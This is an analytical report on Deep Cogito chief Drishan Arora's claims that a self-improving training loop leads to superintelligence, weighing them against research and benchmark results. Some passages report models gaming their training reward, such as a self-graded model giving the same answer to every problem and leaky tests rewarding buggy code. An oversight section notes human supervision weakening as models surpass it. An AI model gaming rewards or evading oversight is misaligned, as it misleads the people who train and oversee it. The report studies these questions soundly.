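# Drishan Arora's claims about self-improving AI as the path to superintelligence

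## What Arora has said, from 2025 to 2026

Drishan Arora is the co-founder and chief executive of Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company that takes openly released language models and trains them further. Since April 2025, he and the company have said that a training loop, repeated often enough, can make a language model better than the people or models that taught it. They present this as a way to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In each round of the loop, the model uses extra computation to reach a better answer than it would give directly (amplification), and training then teaches it to give that better answer directly (distillation). The company calls the repeated process iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

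Arora came to this from search. The technology news site VentureBeat describes him as a former senior software engineer at Google who says he led the language-model work for its generative search product. He founded Deep Cogito in 2024 with Dhruv Malrana, also from Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026). (An older investor's profile, South Park Commons' *Deep Cogito*, gives the co-founder's surname as Malhotra.)

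Arora first aimed for something more modest than superintelligence. The investor Aditya Agarwal (2026), in *Why We Backed Deep Cogito*, recalls that the two founders joined the South Park Commons fellowship in March 2024 with an application that described a search company. Arora then explained that he actually planned to improve the training of open models and make Meta's Llama 3 as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. In Agarwal's account, Meta and Google released stronger open models within months, which made the approach obsolete, and Arora started again from the new ones.

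### Base models, post-training and overseers

Developers build a large language model in two stages. First they train it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because a lot of text runs that way. In the second stage, post-training, developers make the base model useful and capable by showing it good answers or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and is rewarded for doing well. Deep Cogito leaves most of the first stage to others. Its first models started from base models by Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen).

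Post-training needs a source of judgement about what makes a good answer, which Arora's company calls the overseer. "Teacher" means the same here. The overseer may be people who write sample answers or rank the model's attempts, or a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to reproduce.

### Four claims of different strength

Arora and the company have made several claims about the loop that need very different amounts of evidence:

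- (a) The loop improves a model.
- (b) The loop can take a model past its teacher.
- (c) The loop can go on improving a model without any fixed limit.
- (d) The loop leads to superintelligence.

A model might slightly surpass its teacher and then stop improving, in which case (b) is true and (c) is false. Even improvement that never stops can have a limit. If each round adds half as much as the previous one, the total never exceeds twice the first round's gain. Either of (c) and (d) could also be true without the other. Unlimited progress in mathematics alone would not be superintelligence, which requires breadth, and a loop with a fixed limit could still lead to superintelligence if the limit were far enough above the best humans.

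These claims appear only in three launch posts, a funding announcement, posts on X, and remarks relayed by journalists, a supplier and an investor. There is no long interview in which Arora answers objections. The launch posts use "we" and name no author, so this section treats them as the company's words. It is sometimes hard to tell how far Arora's own words differ from them.

### April 2025: a ceiling, and a method without it

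Deep Cogito released its first five models on 8 April 2025. The accompanying post, *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), argues that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo became superhuman by both reasoning better with more computation and improving themselves without a strict limit set by an outside overseer. Language models had made progress on the first, according to the post, but their training still tied them to their overseers. A small model that learns from a larger one inherits the larger one's upper bound. The largest models are constrained by human intellectual ability because they learn mostly from data that people have curated.

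Arora himself made the same point to Runpod, which rents out computing power and supplied some for this training. "Both these methods have a ceiling," he said of human supervision and supervision by a larger model.

The company described IDA, by contrast, as "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". This is claim (b), which rules out one particular limit but leaves open whether there are others. The company wrote that a model's abilities would instead depend more and more on computing resources and "the efficacy of the amplification-distillation process". If that process stops being effective after some number of rounds, the loop will still reach a limit. In the same passage, the company used the phrase "positive feedback loop", which is closer to (c), but it did not write that the feedback would continue indefinitely.

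Claim (d) is in the post's subtitle, which introduces IDA "as a path to general superintelligence". The claim is weaker in the body, where the method "may offer a structured and efficient path" beyond current limits and the company's work so far is "an initial approach". Arora dropped the "may" when he told Runpod that "this methodology provides a path to super-intelligence". The rest of his sentence, about capabilities "we have yet to imagine", also appears nearly word for word in the company's description of itself, so the quotation may well be prepared text.

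Deep Cogito reported that initial experiments "indicate" the approach can systematically improve performance and generalise to most tasks, which is claim (a). In a footnote, the company adds that it used the method in every domain, including those where a program cannot check the answer as it can in coding and mathematics. If the loop worked equally well in all of them, that would considerably strengthen claim (d), but the footnote covers only where the company applied the method, not how well it worked.

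VentureBeat reported two further remarks from that month. Arora wrote on X that the new models were "the strongest open models at their scale". This compares them with rivals and has no bearing on (b), (c) or (d). He also told the site, in its paraphrase, that practical usefulness is a truer test than benchmarks, and that the company was at the start of what it believed was a steep scaling curve. The launch post has the phrase "early stages of this scaling curve" but doesn't describe the curve as steep. Either Arora added the adjective in conversation or the reporter did, which matters somewhat because calling the curve steep is a prediction about how much the models will improve with each further round or dollar.

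### July 2025: "a tractable machine learning problem"

Deep Cogito made the strongest statement in the record on 31 July 2025, when it released four larger models. "Building superintelligence is fundamentally a tractable machine learning problem," the company wrote in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025). It planned first to develop a "scalable training recipe for unbounded iterative intelligence improvements", then to apply more computing power to "go beyond human performance".

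"Unbounded" expresses claim (c), and the April post had no equivalent word. The plan also makes (d) depend on (c), because once the recipe exists, the only remaining step is to pay for computation. But the company proposed to develop the recipe and did not write that it had one. Elsewhere in the post, it called improving a model's underlying intelligence "a much harder problem" than letting the model reason for longer, and said that it needed "technical breakthroughs" to do so. This is consistent with "tractable" if the word means that researchers know which problem to work on, but most readers would take it to mean more than that.

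The company's account of its April release changed in a similar way. In April, it described IDA as free from the overseer's limit. In July, it said a training signal without that limit had been its "main focus", which leaves open whether it had achieved one.

The post is also inconsistent about what the new models demonstrate. In the summary at the top, the company called them "a strong proof of concept for self-improvement", which is roughly claim (a). Further down, it wrote that it had trained them to build a recipe that would serve as "a strong proof of concept for superintelligence", which is claim (d). It is hard to see how the models could support claim (d), since the company itself placed them slightly below the best closed models of the day. At most, they could show that one ingredient works.

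Arora's own statements from that summer are milder. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big, releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* quotes a thread on X in which he attributed reasoning chains 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to "a better intuition of the trajectory to take". A reasoning chain is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. He and the company use "intuition" to mean a model's ability to pick a promising line of thought early, without searching through many. This is evidence for (a) at best, since it compares a Cogito model with another laboratory's model and doesn't show how one round of the loop compares with the next.

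VentureBeat also reports that Arora described the company's roadmap as "hill climbing", in which it runs the models, learns from their reasoning, distils it, and repeats. In optimisation, hill climbing is a search that accepts any step that improves the result. Such a search can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so someone could follow this roadmap faithfully and still find that (c) is false.

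### November 2025: benchmarks and shorter reasoning

The next release, on 19 November 2025, was a single model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Deep Cogito's launch post, *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), called it the best open-weight model by a US company. Open-weight means anyone can download the trained parameters. The company based this claim on benchmark scores and low usage of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It attributed the model's short reasoning chains to process supervision, training that grades the steps of a reasoning chain as well as the final answer.

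The company did not mention superintelligence, IDA or overseers in the post. Strictly speaking, it made none of the four claims there, because even claim (a) is about a repeated loop, whereas the company described a training technique and its result.

This is weak evidence that the emphasis changed, because the post is a short release note for people who might use the model. On Hugging Face, the site where it publishes its models, Deep Cogito still introduces itself with the sentence "We are building general superintelligence." That page is undated, so it doesn't settle the question either.

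### August 2026: new money and a longer horizon

On 26 August 2026 Deep Cogito announced that it had raised $43 million in a round led by the investment firm TQ Ventures. SiliconANGLE reported that this brought its total funding to more than $56 million. An earlier $13 million round had closed in November 2024. In the announcement the company described IDA as "one of" its research directions and surpassing the limits of human data as a long-term goal. This is a more cautious version of (b) than in April 2025, when the company presented IDA as already free of the overseer's limit.

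By then the company was also selling a platform on which other companies develop custom models from their internal data, according to SiliconANGLE, which reports that the security company Zscaler is both a customer and an investor. Deep Cogito plans to use the new money to expand that business, hire researchers and release more open models. Its newest model was still the one from November 2025. In an undated customer story, Together AI, another supplier of computing power, introduces Deep Cogito as a laboratory that builds specialised models for enterprises, and mentions IDA only briefly.

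The investors, by contrast, used stronger language. Agarwal calls IDA the company's "core research direction", and the description above his essay uses the term "recursive self-improvement" rather than the "iterative self-improvement" of the launch posts. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI improving AI so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, whereas an iterative process may get harder with every round.

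Agarwal's commercial argument does not depend on any of this. He thinks most models that others have post-trained are "badly under-elicited", meaning that the intelligence is already in the weights but nobody is getting it out. If he is right, better post-training could be very valuable, and claim (a) would be true. But drawing out what a base model already contains is different from adding to it, and a company could succeed completely at drawing it out without making any progress on (c).

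The sums raised by other startups also give a sense of scale for the plan to "use more compute." SiliconANGLE names two working on self-improving AI that raised money in the same year. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April, and Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May.

### Oversight and openness

Arora and his company, Deep Cogito, have said little about safety. In the April 2025 post, the company called IDA an "alignment strategy". In AI safety, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend, but Deep Cogito used the word for a method whose stated purpose is greater capability. When Agarwal writes that Arora hoped to match GPT-4 "through much better alignment", he clearly means better post-training.

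The company's only direct statement is in the July 2025 post. After describing its two steps to superintelligence, Deep Cogito added that every part of the process must also work for systems smarter than humans. As an example, it cited the need for "techniques that can reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans". It proposed no such technique and did not make the second step conditional on having one.

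Agarwal reports a fuller argument by Arora. He says Arora thinks human oversight will soon be inadequate, because once models clearly surpass their supervisors in intelligence, training methods that rely on human judgement will carry over to new situations in ways that nobody can check. On this account, it matters a great deal whether the most advanced models are open to inspection and where their developers build them. Agarwal does not quote Arora here, and it is unclear whether the conclusion about openness is Arora's or Agarwal's.

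This is in tension with the argument of April 2025, in which the human overseer was a limit that training had to get past. In Agarwal's version, the overseer's weakness is a danger. Both can be right, but if they are, making a model's training depend less on human judgement also makes people less able to catch when the training goes wrong. The launch posts do not discuss this drawback of the loop. Openness is a partial answer, because published weights let outside researchers test a model. But they also let anyone remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the weights after release.

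The company promised in its first two launch posts that all its models will be open source, and it has published the weights of each release. The term overstates how open some of them are. VentureBeat noted that the first models came under Meta's Llama licence, which requires a separate paid licence above 700 million monthly users. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks what developers disclose about their models, recorded downloadable weights for v2.1 but no sources for the post-training data, no training code in the public repository and no peer-reviewed paper. Outsiders can therefore examine the finished model but cannot rerun the training or check how much each round of the loop contributed.

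## How a training loop could pass its teacher

Suppose developers want a language model to get better at competition mathematics. In each round of the loop, the model uses extra computation on each problem. It may write a long reasoning chain, make fifty separate attempts, or check its answers for mistakes. Deep Cogito gives similar examples of its own amplification step. A selection rule then keeps the better outputs, such as those that match an answer key or those that most attempts agree on. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces outputs like these without the extra computation. The next round starts from the adjusted model, whose first attempts are now better, so the same amount of extra computation should produce better answers than it did in the previous round.

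The loop needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, but it doesn't need a teacher who can solve the problems. Whether a model can pass its teacher depends mostly on where those judgments come from.

In its second generation of models, Deep Cogito tried to make the model absorb the reasoning as well as the answers, so that it could "directly guess the results of running reasoning". For three of the four models it released in July 2025, training aimed mainly to improve the answers given without a reasoning chain. For the largest, the company graded both the final answer and the reasoning itself, to discourage wandering and improve the model's "intuition". Most reasoning models are rewarded only for the final answer, so a long, wandering chain that ends correctly scores as high as a short one.

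Grading the steps could catch correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, as well as shorten the chains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automatic grading, points out that accepting such an answer is a grading error if the aim is valid reasoning. But the company's launch posts do not explain what judges the steps.

### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

The company's precedent for the loop is AlphaGo, and the purest version of that program is AlphaGo Zero (2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started with a neural network that had random parameters and no training on human games. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, the amplification step uses a tree search to run 1,600 simulations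 of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that have a high probability from the network or have turned out well so far. The number of simulations that pass through each move gives a new set of probabilities, usually much better than the network's own. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the actual winner, and the improved network guides the searches in the next games.

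After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours, so in Go, at least, self-play led to stronger play than learning from experts.

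The final version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, it rated slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. This is mixed evidence for Arora's idea of intuition. Search still improved play a lot after 29 million games, so the loop still had better play to learn from. But the network had learned only part of what search could do, which suggests that intuition can replace some of a model's reasoning but not most of it.

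*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes the general form, which it calls expert iteration. A slow "expert", usually a search, finds good moves, and a fast "apprentice" network learns to imitate it and then guides the next search. Progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. In experiments on the board game Hex, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. This supports Arora's view that a better sense of where to look can help more than a longer search.

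Go also has features that help the loop and that most language tasks lack. Its rules are exact, so a search can simulate future moves without error, and every game ends with a certain winner. Self-play supplies endless new games against an opponent of exactly the right strength. A search can't simulate 1,600 outcomes of a draft contract in the same way to find the best wording. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped to apply similar techniques to "other structured problems" such as protein folding, a much narrower range of tasks than those people use language for.

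### What an imperfect checker can do

A simple calculation shows how a loop can work without a perfect checker. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p. A checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. If training makes the model reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its new probability of being right is

p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a hundred attempts contain 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones. The checker accepts 27 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, so 27 of the 41 accepted answers, or about 66%, are right. Each further round multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, which is 4.5 here.

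| Starting p | t | f | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the checker in the top row judges only 85% of them correctly, yet after three rounds the model is right 97.5% of the time. In this sense, a model can pass its teacher. If t equals f, the model's accuracy stays the same, and if f is larger, it falls. If the model never produces a right answer, the checker has none to select and the model can't improve.

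The calculation assumes perfect distillation, a checker whose error rates stay fixed, and the same p for every problem. In practice p varies between problems, and where it starts at zero it stays at zero unless practice on other problems helps. Without that help, the loop's accuracy approaches the share of problems that the model could sometimes solve at the start.

Research on reinforcement learning finds the same threshold. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), wrong answers take over when f exceeds t, but when t exceeds f they die out, and the checker's errors mostly just slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers added errors to the pass-or-fail results of program tests. The model's best average test score was 0.89 with 5% errors in both directions, 0.87 with 30%, and 0.78 with 50%, when the checker is no better than a coin toss. Most of these figures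 come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Real checkers' errors, however, are not random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real test suites that accept too many programs. As the theory predicts, wrong solutions did not multiply overall. But in a run that looked harmless on average, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

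### Models that grade themselves

An answer key limits the loop to problems that someone has already solved. To go further, a model might grade its own answers, which works if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Mind the Gap*. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model judge them, and compared the accuracy of the answers it kept with that of all 128. The difference, which they call the generation-verification gap, is roughly how much accuracy one round of self-training can add.

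Larger models generally had larger gaps relative to their room for improvement, while the smallest had none. On trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, the largest model got 9% right, and filtering its own answers raised that to about 26%. Smaller models in the same family gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't reason well enough to check a completed grid.

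Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, using four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four. Progress in the worked example also slows after three rounds, but only because the model is nearly perfect by then. Song and colleagues suggest that their models stopped improving because they settled on wrong answers to some questions and no longer produced the rare correct ones. They also found that a given checker becomes less useful as the model it checks gets stronger, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. The error rates therefore get worse as the model improves, rather than staying fixed, which counts against claim (c), that the loop can improve a model without any fixed limit.

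There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that a model training on its own judgements can't create information it didn't already have. They argue that self-training instead "sharpens" the model, so that it readily gives good answers it could previously find only with a lot of computation. In their analysis, the simplest version works when the model already gives good answers with reasonable probability, which is the requirement that p not be too close to zero. A version that deliberately explores unusual answers can work without meeting this requirement. Sharpening is close to what the investor Aditya Agarwal means when he calls existing models under-elicited.

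The limit on information matters much more in some fields than in others. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without any other outside information about the game. Mathematics is similar, since a theorem follows from axioms that the model may already know. But a model cannot learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run just by thinking longer.

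*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested self-grading in a longer training run. The model made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and was rewarded for each attempt that matched the most common answer. At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate test problems. On two of the three training sets, it worked as well as training with the real answers. On the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with real answers kept improving the model. The self-trained model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees that its attempts agree.

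*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model, which was asked how much sucrose a solution requires. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts gave 0, so it received full marks.

The formula helps explain both the gain and the collapse. A majority vote accepts only the most common answer, so t is 1 and f is 0 when that answer is right, and t is 0 when it is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training therefore makes the model more certain of the answers it already tends to give. This helps a lot at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

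Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent the collapse, but each has a drawback for open-ended improvement. Stopping training at peak performance requires some problems with known answers. Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model ties training to that model's judgement. Training on only the easiest third of the problems worked well, but the model needs the least help with those. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still have not settled when training without known answers works.

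### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Even with reliable answers to train on, a loop might only make a model more consistent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

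Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the researchers read the reasoning chains for the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set, the base model had produced at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already find sometimes, but had also made it lose some of them.

This loss may not matter to a user who needs one good answer, since a correct solution among 128 attempts is useless to anyone who can't identify it. It is more serious for a repeated loop, because each round selects from what the model can still produce. Song and colleagues also saw this range shrink over successive rounds. The effect persists in newer models. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, while the share of problems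 it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did expand what a model could solve. Arora says this method has a ceiling. Both can be true, because distillation can greatly improve a weak model, but the strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from.

The main reply is the ProRL paper (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises this side of the debate as arguing that, with enough training time and unfamiliar kinds of task, reinforcement learning can lead models to really new solutions. The same review considers the question unresolved, and suggests that training mostly sharpens a model on problems it can already solve but may produce new abilities near the edge of its competence. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025)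 suggests one way this could happen, which is that reinforcement learning combines skills the model already has separately.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. In the worked example, anything that raises p slightly above zero is enough to start the loop, such as practice on easier problems or a hint from a teacher. A hint relies on the teacher again, but only to start the loop.

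The strongest recent evidence for long training comes from Microsoft AI (2026), which reports steady gains from a long period of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. The model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 97% on a 2025 mathematics competition. Microsoft trained it without distillation from other developers' models, so a developer can build a strong reasoning model without using another developer's model as a teacher. Microsoft describes the improvement as "log-linear", which usually means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. Such improvement need not have a fixed limit, but the training quickly becomes expensive.

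### Fields without an answer key

Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result. Deep Cogito says it uses its method in other fields too, but it does not explain how it judges results for tasks such as writing an essay or giving legal advice. The usual substitutes are a language model scoring answers against a list of criteria, agreement among the model's own attempts, or human judgement. Human judgement brings back the overseer that the loop was supposed to surpass, and people did supply some of the material for Deep Cogito's models, as the company's cost figure for them includes "synthetic and human data generation".

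Claim (a), that the loop improves a model, is still plausible in these fields. Many people can recognise good writing that they couldn't produce, and if a model can too, sharpening should work. Claim (b), that the loop can take a model past its teacher, is harder to support. A model judging its own essays has no outside check on its taste, so training will reinforce whatever it wrongly rates highly. The trivia results also suggest that self-grading can gain almost nothing in some fields.

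### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a model has now contributed something that no human teacher could have supplied. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and that, by his account, Claude supplied an essential idea for a late part of the proof. The published version is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support the proof-checking program Lean endorsed it the day after the announcement.

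Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. In the worked example's terms, f is close to zero, so the checker can pick out a correct proof even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. People still have to confirm that the code states what mathematicians meant, but they don't need to be able to find the proof or even follow it.

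This is strong evidence that human ability does not limit what AI can achieve where results can be checked mechanically. It is much weaker evidence for Arora's recipe. Claude is not a Deep Cogito model, and Alpöge guided it, so the proof was not the model's work alone. The proof also shows only what search with a strict checker can find, which is the amplification half of the loop. Arora's argument also requires the other half, in which a model trained on such discoveries makes the next ones more easily.

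## What the Cogito models show

Deep Cogito's three releases are the only direct evidence on whether its own loop can do this. Convincing evidence that a model had passed its teacher would look something like this:

- The developer names the teacher, and the new model beats it on fresh questions that neither could have met in training.
- The developer gives scores after each round, so that readers can see whether the gains hold up or shrink.
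- A control model, which gets the same data and computation but not the loop, does worse.
- No stronger model supplied the training data. Otherwise the gains could come from ordinary distillation.
- Outsiders can repeat the training and get a similar result.

No release is known to fully meet any of these conditions, but the published scores give some idea of how well each half of the loop works.

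### Version 1 and the missing teacher

A small team built the first five models in about 75 days. The models' best-known result is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the Cogito model with 70 billion parameters (70B) scored 91.7%, against 85.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. But Deep Cogito describes Llama 3.3 as distilled from Meta's 405B model, so outscoring it doesn't show that Cogito could outscore a model used as a teacher.

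Cogito may also have beaten the 405B model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 85.2% on MMLU for the 405B base model. The post-trained version would have scored higher, though probably still below Cogito's 91.7%. However, the 405B model was the teacher model for Cogito's rival, and Cogito's developer has not said who or what taught Cogito.

MMLU is also an old public test. Deep Cogito removed test questions from its training data by string matching, which finds exact copies but can miss reworded or translated questions. The company also ran LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions. VentureBeat reports an aggregate score, apparently from LiveBench, of 54.5% for Cogito 70B and 53.3% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. This lead is much smaller, and it is over a different rival.

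Each Cogito model can answer directly or write a reasoning chain first, so the MMLU scores also show how much amplification adds. Reasoning raised the 3B model's score from 65.4% to 72.6% and the 8B model's from 80.5% to 83.1%, but the 70B model's score fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. Perhaps the 70B model had already learned what reasoning could add, or reasoning can't help with the questions it still missed. Either way, the model would have had no better answers to learn from in another round on this test.

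On MATH, a set of competition problems, the first Cogito models scored lower than Llama models that DeepSeek had trained by ordinary distillation, using the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1. At 70B, Cogito scored 83.3% in reasoning mode and DeepSeek's model scored 89.0%. At 8B, the scores were 60.2% and 80.6%. A program can check answers in mathematics, so IDA's loop should do especially well there. The result is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that IDA is more efficient and scalable than distillation from larger models. One partial explanation is that Deep Cogito had chosen not to train for very long reasoning chains, which tend to help on hard problems.

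Cogito 8B scored over 89% on every type of tool call, in which a model uses external software, while Llama 3.1 8B scored between 35% and 54%. In a footnote, Deep Cogito itself attributed most of this difference to Meta's weak post-training for that task. Weak post-training by rivals could also account for some of Cogito's lead in the other comparisons. This may be why the 14B and 32B models led their Qwen2.5 counterparts by only 2 to 3 points on aggregate scores, while Cogito 8B led Llama by 12.8 points on MMLU.

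### What shorter reasoning is evidence of

By Deep Cogito's own measurements, its largest July 2025 model, with 671 billion parameters, matched R1 0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. The company also wrote that the model fell short of two closed models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, and that both of these were stronger than its chosen benchmarks might suggest.

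In a company test reported by VentureBeat, Cogito used fewer than 100 tokens to answer whether a train travelling at 80 mph can cover 240 miles in under two and a half hours. It calculated that the trip takes three hours and answered no. R1 used more than 200 tokens to reach the same answer.

Deep Cogito's headline result is about the same accuracy as R1 0528 with reasoning 40% as long. Successful distillation should produce this kind of gain, but the gain is not evidence of a higher limit on what the model can solve. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems with 1,000 tokens each, 80% with 10,000, and still only 80% with 100,000. Distillation might let it reach 80% with 4,000 tokens, which would make it cheaper and faster to run without raising its best score. If the limit had risen, the model would solve more than 80% when given as many tokens as it could use.

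Cogito's short reasoning chains are ambiguous evidence even of distillation. The company graded the reasoning partly to discourage wandering, so the chains may be short because it trained for that, not because the model has better intuition. A model could learn to skip repetitive checking without getting better at choosing which approach to pursue. One way to tell would be to limit R1's chains to the length of Cogito's and compare the scores, but the company has not published such a test.

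R1 0528 is also easy to beat on length. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* records that it wrote 49 million tokens over a standard set of evaluations, against an average of 15 million for comparable open models, some of which don't write reasoning chains. A 60% saving would bring it to about 20 million. Other developers have found other ways to keep reasoning short. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used half as many tokens as o3 on the same tests.

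Deep Cogito made efficiency the main selling point of v2.1 in November 2025. A chart in The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek model* gives an average of 4,894 tokens per benchmark question for v2.1 and 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest in the comparison. Lower token use benefits users who pay by the token. Shorter reasoning chains might also help the self-improvement loop, because Deep Cogito says they are easier to distil in the next step. That would make another round cheaper but wouldn't guarantee a better model.

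### What the $3.5 million bought

By July 2025 Deep Cogito had spent less than $3.5 million in total on training models of eight sizes, from 3B to 671B parameters, and on more than a thousand experiments. The experiments therefore cost less than $3,500 each on average, and most must have been small.

The figure excludes the base models, which other companies had already paid for. VentureBeat's comparison with the $100 million or more reportedly spent on some of OpenAI's leading models therefore sets one stage of training against the whole process. The figure is still small for post-training a 671B model to this level, and it is good evidence that the method is economical.

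The money also paid for the training data. Some of that data came from people, although the investor Agarwal mentions only synthetic data when he repeats the cost figure. The company has not said how much people contributed or which models wrote the synthetic part. If a stronger model wrote much of it, Cogito's gains could be partly ordinary distillation. The low cost also means nobody has yet tested the loop at scale. The company wrote in the same post that it had not yet given the models as much computation as post-training usually needs.

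### Independent scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran its own tests of v2.1. LLMBase's *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning) vs Qwen3 Next 80B A3B (Reasoning)* lists the results beside those of an Alibaba model that came out two months earlier and has about an eighth as many parameters. The table also includes the launch scores from Together AI's *Cogito v2.1 671B* and DeepSeek's own scores for R1 0528, as listed by NVIDIA and SemiAnalysis.

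| Test | v2.1, launch score | v2.1, independent | Qwen3 Next 80B, independent | R1 0528, DeepSeek's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 72.7% | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.7% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 81.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 84.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | – | 11.0% | 11.7% | 17.7% |
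| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 68.8% | 78.4% | 73.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | – | – | 57.6% |

The science and general-knowledge scores hold up well, but the mathematics score does not. The difference of almost 17 points on AIME 2025 amounts to about five of the test's 30 questions. Deep Cogito made 32 attempts at each question, so its average should be fairly stable. Differences in prompts, limits on output length or hosting could have contributed to the gap, but neither set of scores comes with an explanation.

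The much smaller Qwen model clearly beat Cogito v2.1 in mathematics and programming. It also scored 60% to Cogito's 22% on reasoning over long documents. Cogito did better on difficult tasks in a computer terminal, but both models failed most of them.

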